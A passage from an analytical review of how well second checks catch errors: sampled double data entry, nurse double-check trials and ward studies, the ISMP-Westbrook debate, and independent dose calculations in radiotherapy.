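*A quantifiable alternative to double data entry* (2000) proposes verifying only some of the records under a continuous sampling plan, a method from factory quality control. Typically, inspectors check everything until they find a long enough run without errors, then check only a fraction, and go back to checking everything when an error appears. Managers can work out in advance what the plan will cost and how much it will improve the data. *Study protocol for the development of a European measure of best practice*, which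 describes a study of mental health care, sets a simpler rule. Each centre would enter 10% of its data twice, and any centre above a set error rate would have to enter all of it twice.

Sampling suits research because a few wrong values often make little difference to an average. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* describes four trials of a drug for intestinal worms in which double entry reduced the number of errors but had limited effect on the findings. But wrong values sometimes matter more. In Barchard and Pace's experiment, 66% of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for a standard measure of a questionnaire's reliability.

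A dose is different because a low average error rate doesn't protect the patient who gets a wrong one. If a hospital re-entered a random 10% of its doses, 90% of the entry errors would reach patients without a second entry. The hospital could still use a sample to find which wards or drugs have the most entry errors, and then re-enter every dose for those wards or drugs.

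## Simulation trials of checking by one nurse and by two

Unlike the operators who typed research forms, nurses check medicines while patients and colleagues interrupt them. Simulation trials recreate some of that pressure in a mock ward, where researchers plant errors in the orders, medicines or equipment and count how many the nurses find. Because the researchers know where every planted error is, they can calculate a detection rate, which is much harder on a real ward.

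The three trials below show how much a second nurse adds to checking and which errors two nurses still miss. None of them had the second nurse re-enter the inputs for a dose.

### One nurse, or two working separately

The most recent trial appeared in BMJ Quality & Safety in March 2026. The researchers had earlier watched nurses on real wards but seen too few independent checks to tell whether independence helped. For the trial, they recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and ran 41 two-hour simulations with two nurses in each. The nurses gave sets of medicines that contained planted errors, checking sometimes alone and sometimes as an independent pair, in which each nurse went through the "five rights" separately. The researchers randomised the order of the two conditions and the medicines used in each.

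Over 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 chances to catch an error and caught the error in 72.2% of them. The table breaks down these results, and its last column gives the calculated rate at which a pair would catch errors if each nurse did as well as a nurse working alone and their misses were independent.

| Nurses | Checking alone | Independent pair | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) | Pair, if misses were unrelated |
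|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) | 88.6% |
| Experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) | 86.5% |
| Early-career (under five years) | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) | 92.7% |

The ratio of 1.11 means that, after statistical adjustment, pairs caught 11% more errors than nurses working alone. The unadjusted gap was 11.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 17%. Nurses working alone missed about 34% of the errors, the figure used in the earlier worked examples, and pairs missed about 22%. Experienced nurses cut their misses by more than half when they worked in pairs, but the trial detected no benefit for early-career nurses.

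These rates combine all the planted errors, so they do not show how well the nurses caught wrong doses or wrong calculations. A pair could reliably notice the wrong drug but often miss a weight in pounds.

Pairs also did better in a smaller simulation in a British children's hospital. The 21 nurses noticed 49 of 76 planted problems (64%) when alone and 37 of 42 (88%) when paired, and took about the same time either way. In the 2026 trial, the independent check took 4.96 minutes longer for each set of medicines (confidence interval 2.10 to 7.83).

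ISMP has defended independent double checks by citing studies in which they caught up to 95% of errors, which would cut an error rate of 1 in 10 to 1 in 200. If checks caught 77.7% of errors, as in the 2026 trial, that rate would fall only to about 1 in 45. One of the 95% figures comes from a study of dispensing errors, and another from a test with artificial errors in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders. Neither setting closely resembles a nurse giving a child several medicines at once.

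If the first nurse in a pair missed as many errors as a nurse working alone, the pairs fell far short of 88.6% because the second nurse missed about 66% of the errors that got past the first. That figure would have been 34% if the two nurses' misses had been unrelated. Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence gives 67%.

That could happen without one nurse influencing the other, because some errors are harder to spot and both nurses can miss the same ones. Suppose a nurse working alone found 95% of the easier half of the planted errors and 37.6% of the harder half, which averages to the 66.3% seen in the trial. Two nurses who did not influence each other would then find about 80% of all the errors, close to what the real pairs found.

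Errors that are hard to find cannot explain the result for early-career nurses, whose pairs found a smaller share of the errors than one nurse alone. If the first nurse finds 73% of the errors and reports them all, a second nurse can only add to the total. Chance may account for much of the drop, since the adjusted ratio is very close to 1. If the drop is real, early-career nurses must have found or reported fewer errors when they had a partner.

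### Working less carefully in a pair

As planned, the researchers measured social loafing by comparing nurses who checked alone with nurses who did the same kind of check first in an independent pair, knowing that a colleague would check as well. Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when they worked alone. If that ratio applies to their 73% detection rate when working alone, they found only about 58% of errors as first checkers, and the second nurse raised the pair's total to 67%.

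Westbrook (2026), the trial's lead researcher, argues in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* for ending mandatory double checks. The article reports that nurses as a whole were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when working alone. This figure makes sense only as a measure of each nurse's own performance, because the pairs in the trial caught more errors than single nurses did.

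An effect of that size would explain a little under half of the pairs' shortfall. If each nurse's detection rate fell from 66.3% to about 60% and their misses were otherwise unrelated, a pair would catch about 84% of errors instead of 88.6%. The rest of the drop to 77.7% would have to come from errors that are hard for either nurse to detect, or from some other common cause.

It is less certain that the nurses were loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) defines social loafing as putting less effort into a task in a team than alone. In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others joined in. The evidence for loafing in the 2026 trial was the number of errors found, which measures effort only indirectly. A first checker might also find fewer errors because an unfamiliar procedure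 is distracting, or because a colleague is waiting to start. Cymek argues that researchers need direct measures of effort, such as search time, before they can attribute a poor result to loafing.

Cymek ran two laboratory experiments that imitated the reading of mammograms. In each, participants searched images for rare targets. About 20 worked alone, and 40 worked in teams of two, one after the other. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. Neither inspector showed signs of loafing, and the teams found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms. In the second experiment, the second inspectors could see the marks and spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors. They still found as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms.

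Earlier experiments that Cymek reviews mostly agree. In a simulated chemical plant, people who could see a reliable partner's quality ratings verified much less themselves, but people who could not see them kept up their effort. In a document-checking study, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors if the first had been highly reliable. In tests of copper components, inspectors who expected someone to inspect the part after them did as well as inspectors working alone.

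So the laboratory work points to the second person as the one likely to slacken, and mainly when the first person's answer is visible. The 2026 trial points to the first person in a check where the answers were hidden. One possible reason for the difference is that Cymek's participants did not know their partners or how good they were, whereas the nurses worked alongside theirs. Loafing increases when people expect a partner to perform well, and a nurse two years into the job may well expect that of a senior colleague. (Alone, the early-career nurses in the trial were in fact the better checkers.)

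Separate data entry should discourage loafing by the second person. Someone who only reads over a page can approve it after a glance, but someone who has to fill in an empty weight field must find a weight to enter. The program also keeps both people's entries, and Cymek notes that loafing is closely tied to situations where nobody can tell who contributed what. The first person could still be less careful, knowing that someone else will enter everything again.

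### A wrong dose and a wrong vial

The 2026 detection rates mix different kinds of error, but an earlier trial reported wrong doses separately. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to one of two versions of a simulation involving an adult patient with sepsis. In one version, the nurses gave insulin, which their hospital required two people to check. In the other, they gave the sedative midazolam, which only one person had to check. The researchers planted two errors in each version: a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight and a vial of the wrong drug.

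| Planted error | Single-check pairs (22) | Double-check pairs (21) | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose for weight | 9% | 33% | 5.0 (0.90 to 27.74) |
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 19.9 (1.0 to 408.5) |

Every pair in the double-check group caught the wrong vial, but only seven (33%) caught the wrong dose, compared with two (9%) in the single-check group. The confidence interval for this difference includes no benefit. The two groups also handled different drugs. Nurses know that insulin is dangerous and may have checked it more carefully regardless of the policy.

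Other features of the trial could have hidden part of a real benefit. Four of the 22 single-check pairs chose to double-check anyway, which made the two groups more alike. Some junior nurses also failed to correct a more senior colleague's error, and a second check achieves little if the person who finds an error doesn't mention it. When two people enter the inputs separately, a program can compare the entries and display any mismatch, so neither person has to decide whether to challenge a colleague. They still have to agree on which entry is right, and the senior nurse's view could prevail even if it is wrong.

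Pfeiffer and colleagues think the wrong vial was easier to find than the wrong dose because a nurse could catch it by comparing the label with the order. They argue that catching the wrong dose required a plausibility review, which takes judgement.

This is probably right about how the nurses worked, but a separate calculation could also have caught the error. Take the 11 kg child from the first example, and suppose the order says 360 mg instead of 165 mg. A nurse who compares the order with the syringe sees 360 mg in both places. If the nurse instead takes the weight from the record, enters it with the prescribed 15 mg per kilogram and gets 165 mg, the discrepancy is obvious even to someone who has never given the drug before. The method needs a correct weight in the record and a known dose per kilogram. If either is missing, the nurse has to judge whether 360 mg seems too high.

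The trial by Douglass and colleagues gives separate entry some indirect support, because a fresh calculation can expose the error that most double-checking nurses missed. The trial cannot show how many nurses would have done that calculation correctly while caring for a very sick patient.

### Copying the pump settings first

White, Trbovich and colleagues (2010), in *Checking it twice*, came closer to testing independence. They noted that one frequently cited study reported a detection rate of 93% to 97% for double checks but didn't describe how people did the checking. So they compared two written procedures for the second nurse, with the number of nurses unchanged.

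The setting was an outpatient chemotherapy unit where patients received drugs from portable infusion pumps. After the first nurse had programmed a pump, a second nurse was supposed to copy every value from its screen onto a checklist before comparing the checklist with the drug label and the label with the order. Copying first was meant to make the nurse read the pump without knowing which values it should show.

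When White and colleagues watched 13 nurses on the unit for 30 hours, however, the second nurse tended to look at the label, the order and the pump in turn for each item before writing anything down. The checklist seemed to cause this, because it began with the total dose and the duration of the infusion, neither of which was on the pump's screen. Nurses who worked from top to bottom had to read the label or order first, so they knew what to expect by the time they reached the pump.

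The researchers rearranged the checklist so that its first six items followed the pump's prompts. They added an instruction to compare the patient's armband with the drug label, and a general reminder to stop and ask whether the drug order made sense. Ten nurses from the unit then tried both versions in a laboratory set up like a clinic. Each nurse checked seven pumps with each checklist while looking after other patients, played by actors who kept interrupting the nurse.

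| Planted error | Old checklist | New checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Pump programmed incorrectly | 90% (54 of 60) | 80% (48 of 60) |
| Wrong patient | 15% (3 of 20) | 80% (16 of 20) |
| Label did not match the order | 45% (9 of 20) | 60% (12 of 20) |
| Clinical decision error | 0% (0 of 30) | 0% (0 of 30) |

A specific instruction to look at the armband helped nurses catch the wrong patient, and this was the only statistically significant improvement. Reading the pump before the order was meant to make the check independent, but it did not increase the number of programming errors that nurses caught.

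White and colleagues concluded that they had moved confirmation bias to a later step without removing it. Suppose the order calls for 2.1 mL an hour and the first nurse sets the pump to 1.2. The second nurse correctly copies 1.2 onto the checklist before seeing the order, but may then expect 1.2 and misread the order's 2.1. Under the old procedure, the second nurse would have read the order first and could have misread the pump's 1.2 as 2.1.

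The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it. Perhaps the order of reading makes little difference to such a simple comparison. Nurses already caught 54 of the 60 programming errors with the old checklist, which left little room for improvement, and ten nurses are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

If the explanation is right, the second nurse must write down the number from the order for the check to be independent. In this trial, the nurse wrote down a number but copied it from the pump, whose setting might be wrong. With separate data entry, the nurse would record 2.1 from the order before looking at the pump. A program could then compare the two values, as in the data-entry experiments, whereas White's nurses had to compare them by eye. For comparisons that people must make themselves, Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest reading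 the digits from right to left, so that readers are less likely to see the number they expect.

The clinical decision errors were inappropriate prescriptions, in which the dose, volume or rate could be wrong. The nurses found none of them with either checklist, despite the new reminder to stop and think. Comparing the pump, label and order cannot expose a dose that the doctor should never have ordered if all three match. A second nurse who calculated the dose from the patient's measurements might have found some of these errors, but that calculation would not have revealed an unsuitable drug, or the right dose at the wrong point in a course of treatment.

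### What the second nurse saw and did

The three trials tested different procedures under the name "double check". In White's trial, the second nurse compared the pump, the label and the order with one another. In Douglass's trial, two nurses shared the care of one patient and followed their hospital's rule for insulin. Only the 2026 trial required both nurses to do the whole check separately, and even there they may have checked the dose only by matching the syringe to the order.

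None of the trials tests separate entry of inputs into a dose calculator on its own, so the 77.7% from the 2026 trial is a poor guide to how many mistyped weights a second entry would catch. The 88.3% from the Japanese registry does come from people who typed the data again, but they had no patients to look after. Re-entry ought to catch more than 77.7% of mistyped inputs, because a program compares the two entries and the second person does not have to notice the error, but no trial has confirmed this for doses.

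It is also unclear how much of the pairs' success came from independence. The 2026 trial compared two nurses working separately with one nurse alone, so it changed both the number of nurses and the way they worked. Westbrook describes the trial as the first test of whether independence improves detection. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a third condition in which two nurses checked together and shared what they saw. White and colleagues did vary how independent the check was while keeping the number of nurses the same, and saw no benefit.

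These detection rates may be higher than those in real practice, because the nurses met so many errors. In the 2026 trial, nurses had more than one chance to catch an error for every two doses, and White's nurses faced 13 errors in every seven pumps. Cymek cites research showing that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the data-entry studies, fewer than 1 field in 200 was typically wrong, and a nurse who finds nothing in 199 checks may do the next one less carefully. Rarity should reduce detection by a reviewer more than detection by second entry, because a mismatch between two entries appears whether or not anyone expects it.

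The trials also provide little evidence about false alarms. The 2026 trial's main outcomes were errors detected and time taken, and White and colleagues recorded the same two outcomes. With separate entry, a nurse with other patients waiting would have to resolve every mismatch, including those caused by the second person's own mistakes. A more basic doubt is whether nurses would do the work at all. According to Westbrook, the nurses in the 2026 trial overwhelmingly said that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

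A direct test could give two groups of nurses the same dose calculations with the same planted errors. One group would review the first nurse's inputs and result on the screen, and the other would get only the source record and an empty calculator. Some errors should be mistyped inputs and others wrong values in the record itself, and researchers should measure the detection rate for each type separately. Most calculations should be correct, so that researchers can also count false alarms and see how often a nurse under pressure resolves a mismatch by choosing the wrong number.

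## Double checks observed on hospital wards

In the 2026 simulation trial, pairs of nurses checked medicines separately because the researchers asked them to. On a real ward, a nurse first has to find a free colleague, and nothing stops the two from talking during the check. Researchers who follow nurses on their rounds can see how often the nurses check separately, but have to work out afterwards which doses were wrong.

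### A rule that nurses almost never followed

The most detailed study of this kind took place in a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney in 2016. Seven trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children on nine wards. They noted what each nurse gave and how any second nurse checked it. A reviewer who did not know how each dose had been checked then compared what the nurses gave with the patients' medication charts.

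Hospital policy required an independent double check for most medicines, covering the dose calculation and whether the dose suited the child's weight. According to Westbrook, who led the study, only 1% of the mandatory checks were independent.

| | Double check mandatory | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent double check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed double check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
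| Incomplete check or none | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Errors per 100 double-checked doses | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 other doses | 71 | 37 |
| Adjusted odds ratio for an error (95% confidence interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that double-checked doses had fewer errors after the researchers allowed for differences in patients, nurses and circumstances. The error rates look high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for wrong timing.

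The study found no clear benefit where the check was mandatory, but it mainly tested primed checks, because the researchers had so few independent checks that they pooled the two kinds. Thirty-six doses were too few to settle the question anyway. If half of them had contained an error, chance alone could have moved that figure by about 16 percentage points either way.

The comparison group was also small, with 231 doses, and some of those had been partly checked. That helps explain the wide confidence interval, which runs from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. Primed checks probably do little, but the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

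The method could also miss errors in calculating the ordered dose. If a doctor calculated a dose from a wrong weight and the nurse gave exactly what the doctor ordered, the dose would match the chart, and the reviewer would probably have counted it as correct.

### When nurses chose to check

The optional group consisted of lower-risk medicines such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics. Nurses double-checked about a quarter of these doses, which had fewer errors than the rest. Dose errors seem to account for the difference, with 17.3 per 100 double-checked doses and 29.0 per 100 others. That gap is wider than the gap in total errors, so other kinds of error must have been slightly more common among the double-checked doses.

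The second nurse may have caught some wrong doses, but the nurses chose which doses to check, and those doses may have differed from the rest. Nurses were more likely to ask for a check when they were not multitasking. A nurse with time to ask a colleague also has time to measure carefully, and might have made fewer errors even without the check. The researchers adjusted for multitasking and 12 other factors, but they had no measure of how careful a nurse was.

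The odds ratio could also understate how much the second nurse helped. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, perhaps because they were unsure of the dose. If they mostly asked about doses they found difficult, those doses would have contained more errors to begin with.

Nearly all of these voluntary checks were primed as well. If they did prevent errors, priming can't be the only reason the mandatory checks achieved so little. A nurse who asks for help because a dose looks odd may get more of a colleague's attention than one who needs a signature for the tenth time that shift.

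### What two reviews found

Little research preceded the Sydney study. In *Double checking the administration of medicines*, Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012) found 16 studies published up to October 2010, only three of which focused mainly on measuring errors. One of the three was White's checklist simulation. Another used incident reports from a children's hospital in Glasgow, where reported dispensing errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year after the pharmacy introduced double-checking.

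The third study, the only randomised trial in a clinical setting, ran for 46 weeks on three Australian geriatric wards. Halfway through, one ward switched from one nurse to two and another from two to one, while the third ward used two throughout. The recorded error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a statistically significant difference.

Those rates came from charts and incident reports. The Sydney observers recorded hundreds of times as many errors per dose, so the trial must have missed many errors, even allowing for the observers' broader definition. In their 2020 review of 13 studies, Koyama and colleagues add that errors fell on all three wards as the trial went on, so being studied may have made the nurses more careful.

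Their review includes one more randomised trial on hospital wards, covering 5,238 insulin injections. Double-checking seemed to lower the odds of an error by 28%. Once the researchers allowed for the same nurse giving many injections, the reduction was 15% (odds ratio 0.85, confidence interval 0.59 to 1.21). The trial also counted errors differently in the two groups. Nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, whereas researchers searched the records for errors in the other group. People report fewer errors than a search finds, so this would have made double-checking look better.

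The most favourable result came from a Finnish hospital where observers watched 1,058 doses. Double-checked doses had less than half the odds of an error (odds ratio 0.44, confidence interval 0.27 to 0.72). Koyama and colleagues rated this study as good quality, but the checks were not assigned at random.

None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients, which would be hard to do. Koyama and colleagues cite estimates that 1% to 4% of administration errors cause harm. If the geriatric trial's result was right, a second nurse prevented 86 recorded errors per 100,000 doses, and so perhaps one to three cases of harm. The trial covered 129,234 doses, far too few to detect a difference that small.

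### The second nurse's time

In Sydney, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day and required a double check for 69.3% of them, so second nurses spent

1,800 × 0.693 × 6.4 ÷ 60 ≈ 133 hours a day

on checking. That is roughly the work of 17 nurses on eight-hour shifts, and the researchers put the cost at about A$2.7 million a year. They did not count the time the first nurse spent looking for a colleague.

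This works out at about 107 hours per 1,000 double-checked doses, compared with an estimated 17.1 hours in the geriatric trial, which left out injections. Even at the lower figure, two-nurse rounds took about 20 extra nurse-hours for each recorded error they prevented (17.1 ÷ 0.86). The true number of hours per prevented error was probably lower, because many errors went unrecorded. Halligan, Baxter and colleagues (2025) point out that double-checking can also harm patients by delaying their medicines.

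### How a separate check becomes a signature

The Sydney policy explained independence step by step, so vague instructions can't be the whole reason nurses ignored it. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024) looked for reasons on three children's wards in the north of England, where a pharmacist on the research team observed for 230 hours. Most medicines there required an independent second check, but nurses usually talked each other through it. One nurse described how a colleague shows the bottle, says it is paracetamol and the dose is 3 mL, and waits for a yes or no.

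Some of the causes were physical. The rooms meant for preparing medicines were too small for two nurses to work in comfortably, and on one ward a computer on a trolley took up one person's space. Nurses therefore prepared most medicines at the nurses' station, where alarms, doorbells and questions from parents kept interrupting them.

Familiarity with a dose also discouraged full checks. One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it’s still right today". That reasoning depends on somebody having checked the dose properly on Wednesday. If the dose was calculated from a wrong weight, every later nurse who relies on the earlier checks will repeat the error.

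The hospitals did enforce the second signature. Sutherland and colleagues concluded that primed checking had developed to meet that requirement, and they called the process performative at best. A medication safety officer told them that the children's service had refused outright to drop the rule for oral medicines.

Zhao and colleagues found similar obstacles in their review of 14 studies. In a survey of 48 British children's nurses, 85% named interruptions as a barrier, 83% staff shortages and workload, and 65% the lack of a second nurse. Elsewhere, junior nurses hesitated to ask senior colleagues for fear of annoying them or seeming to question their expertise.

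In a British children's hospital where observers watched 2,000 doses, nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time. They double-checked the dose calculation, the step closest to separate data entry, only 30% of the time, the lowest rate of any step.

Double checks became less common in a Malaysian neonatal unit despite a training programme of lectures, posters and a new written procedure. A second nurse checked the calculation for 79.3% of doses before the programme, and for 4.7% a year after the first observations. The researchers thought this was mainly because nurses had difficulty finding a second nurse and were reluctant to interrupt busy colleagues.

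An American imaging service for children had more success with a much narrower aim. Staff raised the rate of two-person checks of infusion pump settings from 0% to 90% by building the check into the pause before each procedure and changing the electronic record to match. They caught four programming errors before the drugs reached patients, and more than 90% of cases started without delay. However, the service measured whether two people had verified the pump, and that rate can be high even when checks are primed, as it was in Sydney.

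Zhao and colleagues suggest that record systems should let each nurse enter calculations independently and flag any discrepancy. This is nearly the same as separate data entry if each nurse also takes the weight from the source record. The software could hide the answer, so the nurses would no longer have to remember to withhold it. The hospital would still need a second nurse with time to do the work. Zhao and colleagues support this suggestion with a review of alerts that block an order, not a test of two nurses entering the same dose.

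### Should hospitals keep the check?

ISMP defends independent double checks, but not policies like the Sydney hospital's. It advises against requiring them for all children, or even for all high-alert medicines, drugs such as insulin and heparin that are especially dangerous when staff make a mistake with them. It recommends a few properly done checks at the points of greatest risk, with barcode scanning to confirm the drug, dose and patient wherever possible.

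Koyama and colleagues concluded that double-checking had no solid evidence base. In September 2019, ISMP replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that all seven studies in the review that tested for an effect had found fewer errors with a double check. The Sydney researchers later answered that the evidence, which by then included their own, did not support ISMP's claim that the checks were worth the time and effort.

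ISMP's count of seven out of seven is poorly supported. One of the seven studies compared incident reports before and after a hospital changed its policy. Koyama and colleagues give its results as four errors with double-checking and five without, but Alsulami and colleagues reverse the figures. In another study, nine of ten errors reached the patient with double checks, compared with 16 of 23 with single checks. These numbers are too small to be evidence against double-checking, but they don't show that it works either. Several of the other studies relied on staff to report errors, so their agreement could reflect a common bias.

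ISMP argues more convincingly that hardly anyone has studied the practice it recommends. More than half of the 13 studies covered double checks for every type of medicine, and only two were limited to high-alert drugs. The trial by Douglass and colleagues also provides some weak evidence that independence helps, since pairs who checked independently found both planted errors more often than primed pairs. But the trial was small, and nobody had randomly assigned the pairs to either way of checking. ISMP's recommendation therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how people make mistakes.

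Westbrook wants to end mandatory double-checking, and the Sydney study supports part of that case. Nurses at one hospital spent a combined 133 hours a day on checks that were almost never independent and had no detectable effect. The observers' presence probably made nurses follow the policy more closely than usual, so the usual rate of independent checks may be lower than the 1% observed. The study is good evidence against requiring a double check for most medicines. It is much weaker evidence against ISMP's position, because ISMP also regards primed checks as ineffective and warns that nurses cut corners when there are too many checks.

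Westbrook also cites a hospital that stopped requiring the checks. Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, reviewed 37,968 doses of high-risk medicines over 40 months and found that single-checking made no difference to reported medication events. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the share of nurses who favoured single-checking rose from 59% to 94%.

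This is closer to a test of ISMP's advice, since the unit had reserved the check for high-risk drugs. Its weakness is that it relies on reported events. When a second nurse catches an error, somebody may report it. Without the second nurse, the same error might reach the child unnoticed, so reports could stay level or fall even if patients received more wrong doses.

In *Medical error in neonatal units*, Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues (2026) asked 89 Italian neonatal units how they checked the preparation of medicines and how many errors they had recorded in 2020. The results seem at first to count against selective checking.

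| Second nurse checks preparation of | Units | Units reporting five or more errors a year |
|---|---|---|
| All medicines | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| High-alert medicines only | 34 | 24 (71%) |
| No medicines | 24 | 9 (38%) |

Units that checked only high-alert medicines had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors compared with units that checked all medicines. But they reported more errors than units with no check, and it is hard to see how checking some medicines could be worse than checking none.

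A more likely explanation is that the units differed in how well they recorded errors. Units with electronic error reporting had nearly five times the odds of being in the high-error group, and northern units had more than 14 times the odds of those in the south and islands. The analysis of checking did not adjust for either factor. Massenzi and colleagues interpret the result first as a sign that selective checks detect more errors and then as support for checking more thoroughly.

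Westbrook's group and ISMP disagree less than the titles of their publications suggest. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?*, from Westbrook's group, concludes only that independent checks may be unsuitable as a universal strategy, and ISMP has never wanted them everywhere. While the evidence is missing, ISMP would keep the checks for high-risk drugs because they might prevent a disaster, whereas Westbrook would have nurses use the time for something else. Pfeiffer and colleagues doubt that more studies will help until researchers specify exactly what the second person does.

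In one of ISMP's examples of a wasteful check, a nurse recalculates a cancer patient's body surface area, which determines the dose of many chemotherapy drugs, after the prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists have already calculated or checked it. ISMP suggests that the nurse's time might be better spent confirming that the drug is due on that day of treatment. This is sensible if one of the earlier checkers went back to the original height and weight. But if they all used the figures already in the calculation, a nurse who returned to the source record could still catch an error the others had missed.

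## Tests of second dose calculations in radiotherapy

Radiotherapy departments have for decades calculated doses a second time, whereas in most hospital double checks the second person has already been told the answer. Physicists have tested these second calculations against measured doses, a firmer standard than the ward studies had. But most of the tests concern faults in the planning software or in its data about the treatment machine, and few address whether a second calculation would catch a wrong value taken from the patient's record.

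### From a second person to a second program

Before planning software existed, a physicist calculated the monitor units by hand, and a second person repeated the calculation. The physicist worked from beam data, which are measurements of the dose that a machine delivers at different depths and beam sizes. Suppose a machine delivers 1 centigray (a hundredth of a gray, the unit of radiation dose) per monitor unit under standard conditions, and a doctor prescribes 200 centigray to a tumour 10 cm deep, where tissue has cut the dose to 78%. The physicist divides 200 by 0.78 and gets 256 monitor units. A real calculation has more steps.

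If the first person misread the depth as 5 cm, where 92% of the dose remains, they would calculate 217 monitor units and the tumour would get about 15% too little. A second person who took the depth from the record would get 256. This was effectively separate data entry, provided the second person did not start from the first person's worksheet.

Treatment planning systems later took over the first calculation. Departments still did the second, at first by hand and then with another program, into which someone typed the details of the plan. Eventually the second program could read those details from the planning system's files, so nobody had to go back to the patient's record for the second calculation.

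In 2011, Task Group 114 set out rules for this check for treatments simpler than the modulated ones described below. The second calculation should use a different program and separate beam data, and should be done by someone who took no part in the first. Each rule removes a possible shared error. If both programs use the same faulty beam measurement, for instance, they will give the same wrong dose.

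The task group also set tolerances, called action levels, of roughly 2% to 5%, with tighter limits for simple treatments and similar methods of calculation. Entering a depth of 5 cm instead of 10 cm would cause a discrepancy above any of these limits, but a smaller error, such as entering 11 cm, might fall within them. If 75% of the dose remains at 11 cm, the calculation gives 267 monitor units, which is only 4% too high.

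### Retyping or electronic transfer

Task Group 114 ruled that an independent check still serves its purpose if it reads its inputs from the planning system's files, because retyping the inputs causes more errors than transferring them. It also required that somebody independently verify the transferred values.

The argument about retyping is sound, but it mostly concerns false alarms, because a second person's typing error usually causes a mismatch. False alarms could still be common. If the second person makes typing errors at the 0.34% rate found in the Japanese transplant registry, about one in ten checks of a plan with 30 values will contain one. Physicists who see that many false alarms may start to assume that every mismatch is a typing error.

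Electronic transfer has a different weakness. Suppose a doctor prescribes 60 gray and the person planning the treatment enters 66. The planning system produces a plan that delivers 66 gray, and the second program reads the plan's files. The two calculations agree almost perfectly, although the patient would get 10% too much. Only the task group's condition can prevent this, because somebody has to compare the 66 with the signed prescription. If that person just reads over the transferred values, the check has all the weaknesses of a read-through review.

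In a better arrangement, a second person would re-enter from the prescription only the values that someone had typed, such as the prescribed dose and the number of treatment sessions. The planning system produces most of the numbers in a plan, including beam sizes and angles, so retyping those cannot expose a typing error. With three values to re-enter instead of 30, only about 1% of checks would contain a typing error by the second person.

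For the same reason, Task Group 114's ruling is a poor argument against separate data entry for drug doses. A child's dose may depend on one weight and one dose per kilogram, both entered by hand, and typing them again takes seconds and adds few errors.

### Modulated treatments

In intensity-modulated radiotherapy, metal leaves change the shape of each beam so that the dose fits closely around the tumour. In a version called VMAT, the leaves move while the machine rotates around the patient. A plan with 120 leaves, each with 150 positions, contains 18,000 leaf settings. Someone who typed them all at the registry's error rate would make about 61 mistakes. Electronic transfer is the only practical way to run a second calculation for these treatments.

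A decade after its Task Group 114 report, the American Association of Physicists in Medicine published guidance for modulated treatments. *Report of AAPM Task Group 219 on independent calculation-based dose/MU verification* (Zhu, Stathakis and colleagues, 2021) reviews the available methods and advises on testing a check program before use, retesting it regularly and choosing action levels. The guidance treats the second calculation as one part of a quality programme. *The impact of plan complexity on calculation and measurement-based pre-treatment verifications* interprets the guidance to mean that clinics should both recalculate the dose and measure it.

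When Zhu and colleagues surveyed the association's members in 2012, about 31% of respondents did not use a check program for VMAT. More than half of users compared the two doses at only one point in the body, where they could match even if the dose was wrong elsewhere. Only 6% compared doses throughout a volume. The most common limit for intensity-modulated treatments was 5%, but for VMAT the most common answer was that the clinic had not specified one. These figures are old. *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation for head and neck* points out that programs now typically calculate the dose in three dimensions, whereas the task group's report deals mainly with single points.

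### Recalculating doses to a plastic head

The largest test of second calculations used a phantom, a dummy that contains radiation detectors. Clinics that want to join certain American cancer trials have to irradiate a head-and-neck phantom from the Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC), a group that checks the accuracy of radiotherapy. Each clinic plans and delivers the treatment as if for a patient. IROC then compares the dose measured in the phantom with the dose that the clinic's planning system predicted. A clinic passes if the readings from the small dosimeters inside the phantom are within 7% of the prediction and the dose pattern on film matches closely enough.

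The clinics also made their usual measurements before irradiating the phantom, most often with an array of detectors. In *Institutional Patient-specific IMRT QA Does Not Predict Unacceptable Plan Delivery*, which covers 855 irradiations between 2003 and 2013, these measurements detected only 2% to 18% of failures, depending on how the researchers interpreted the results.

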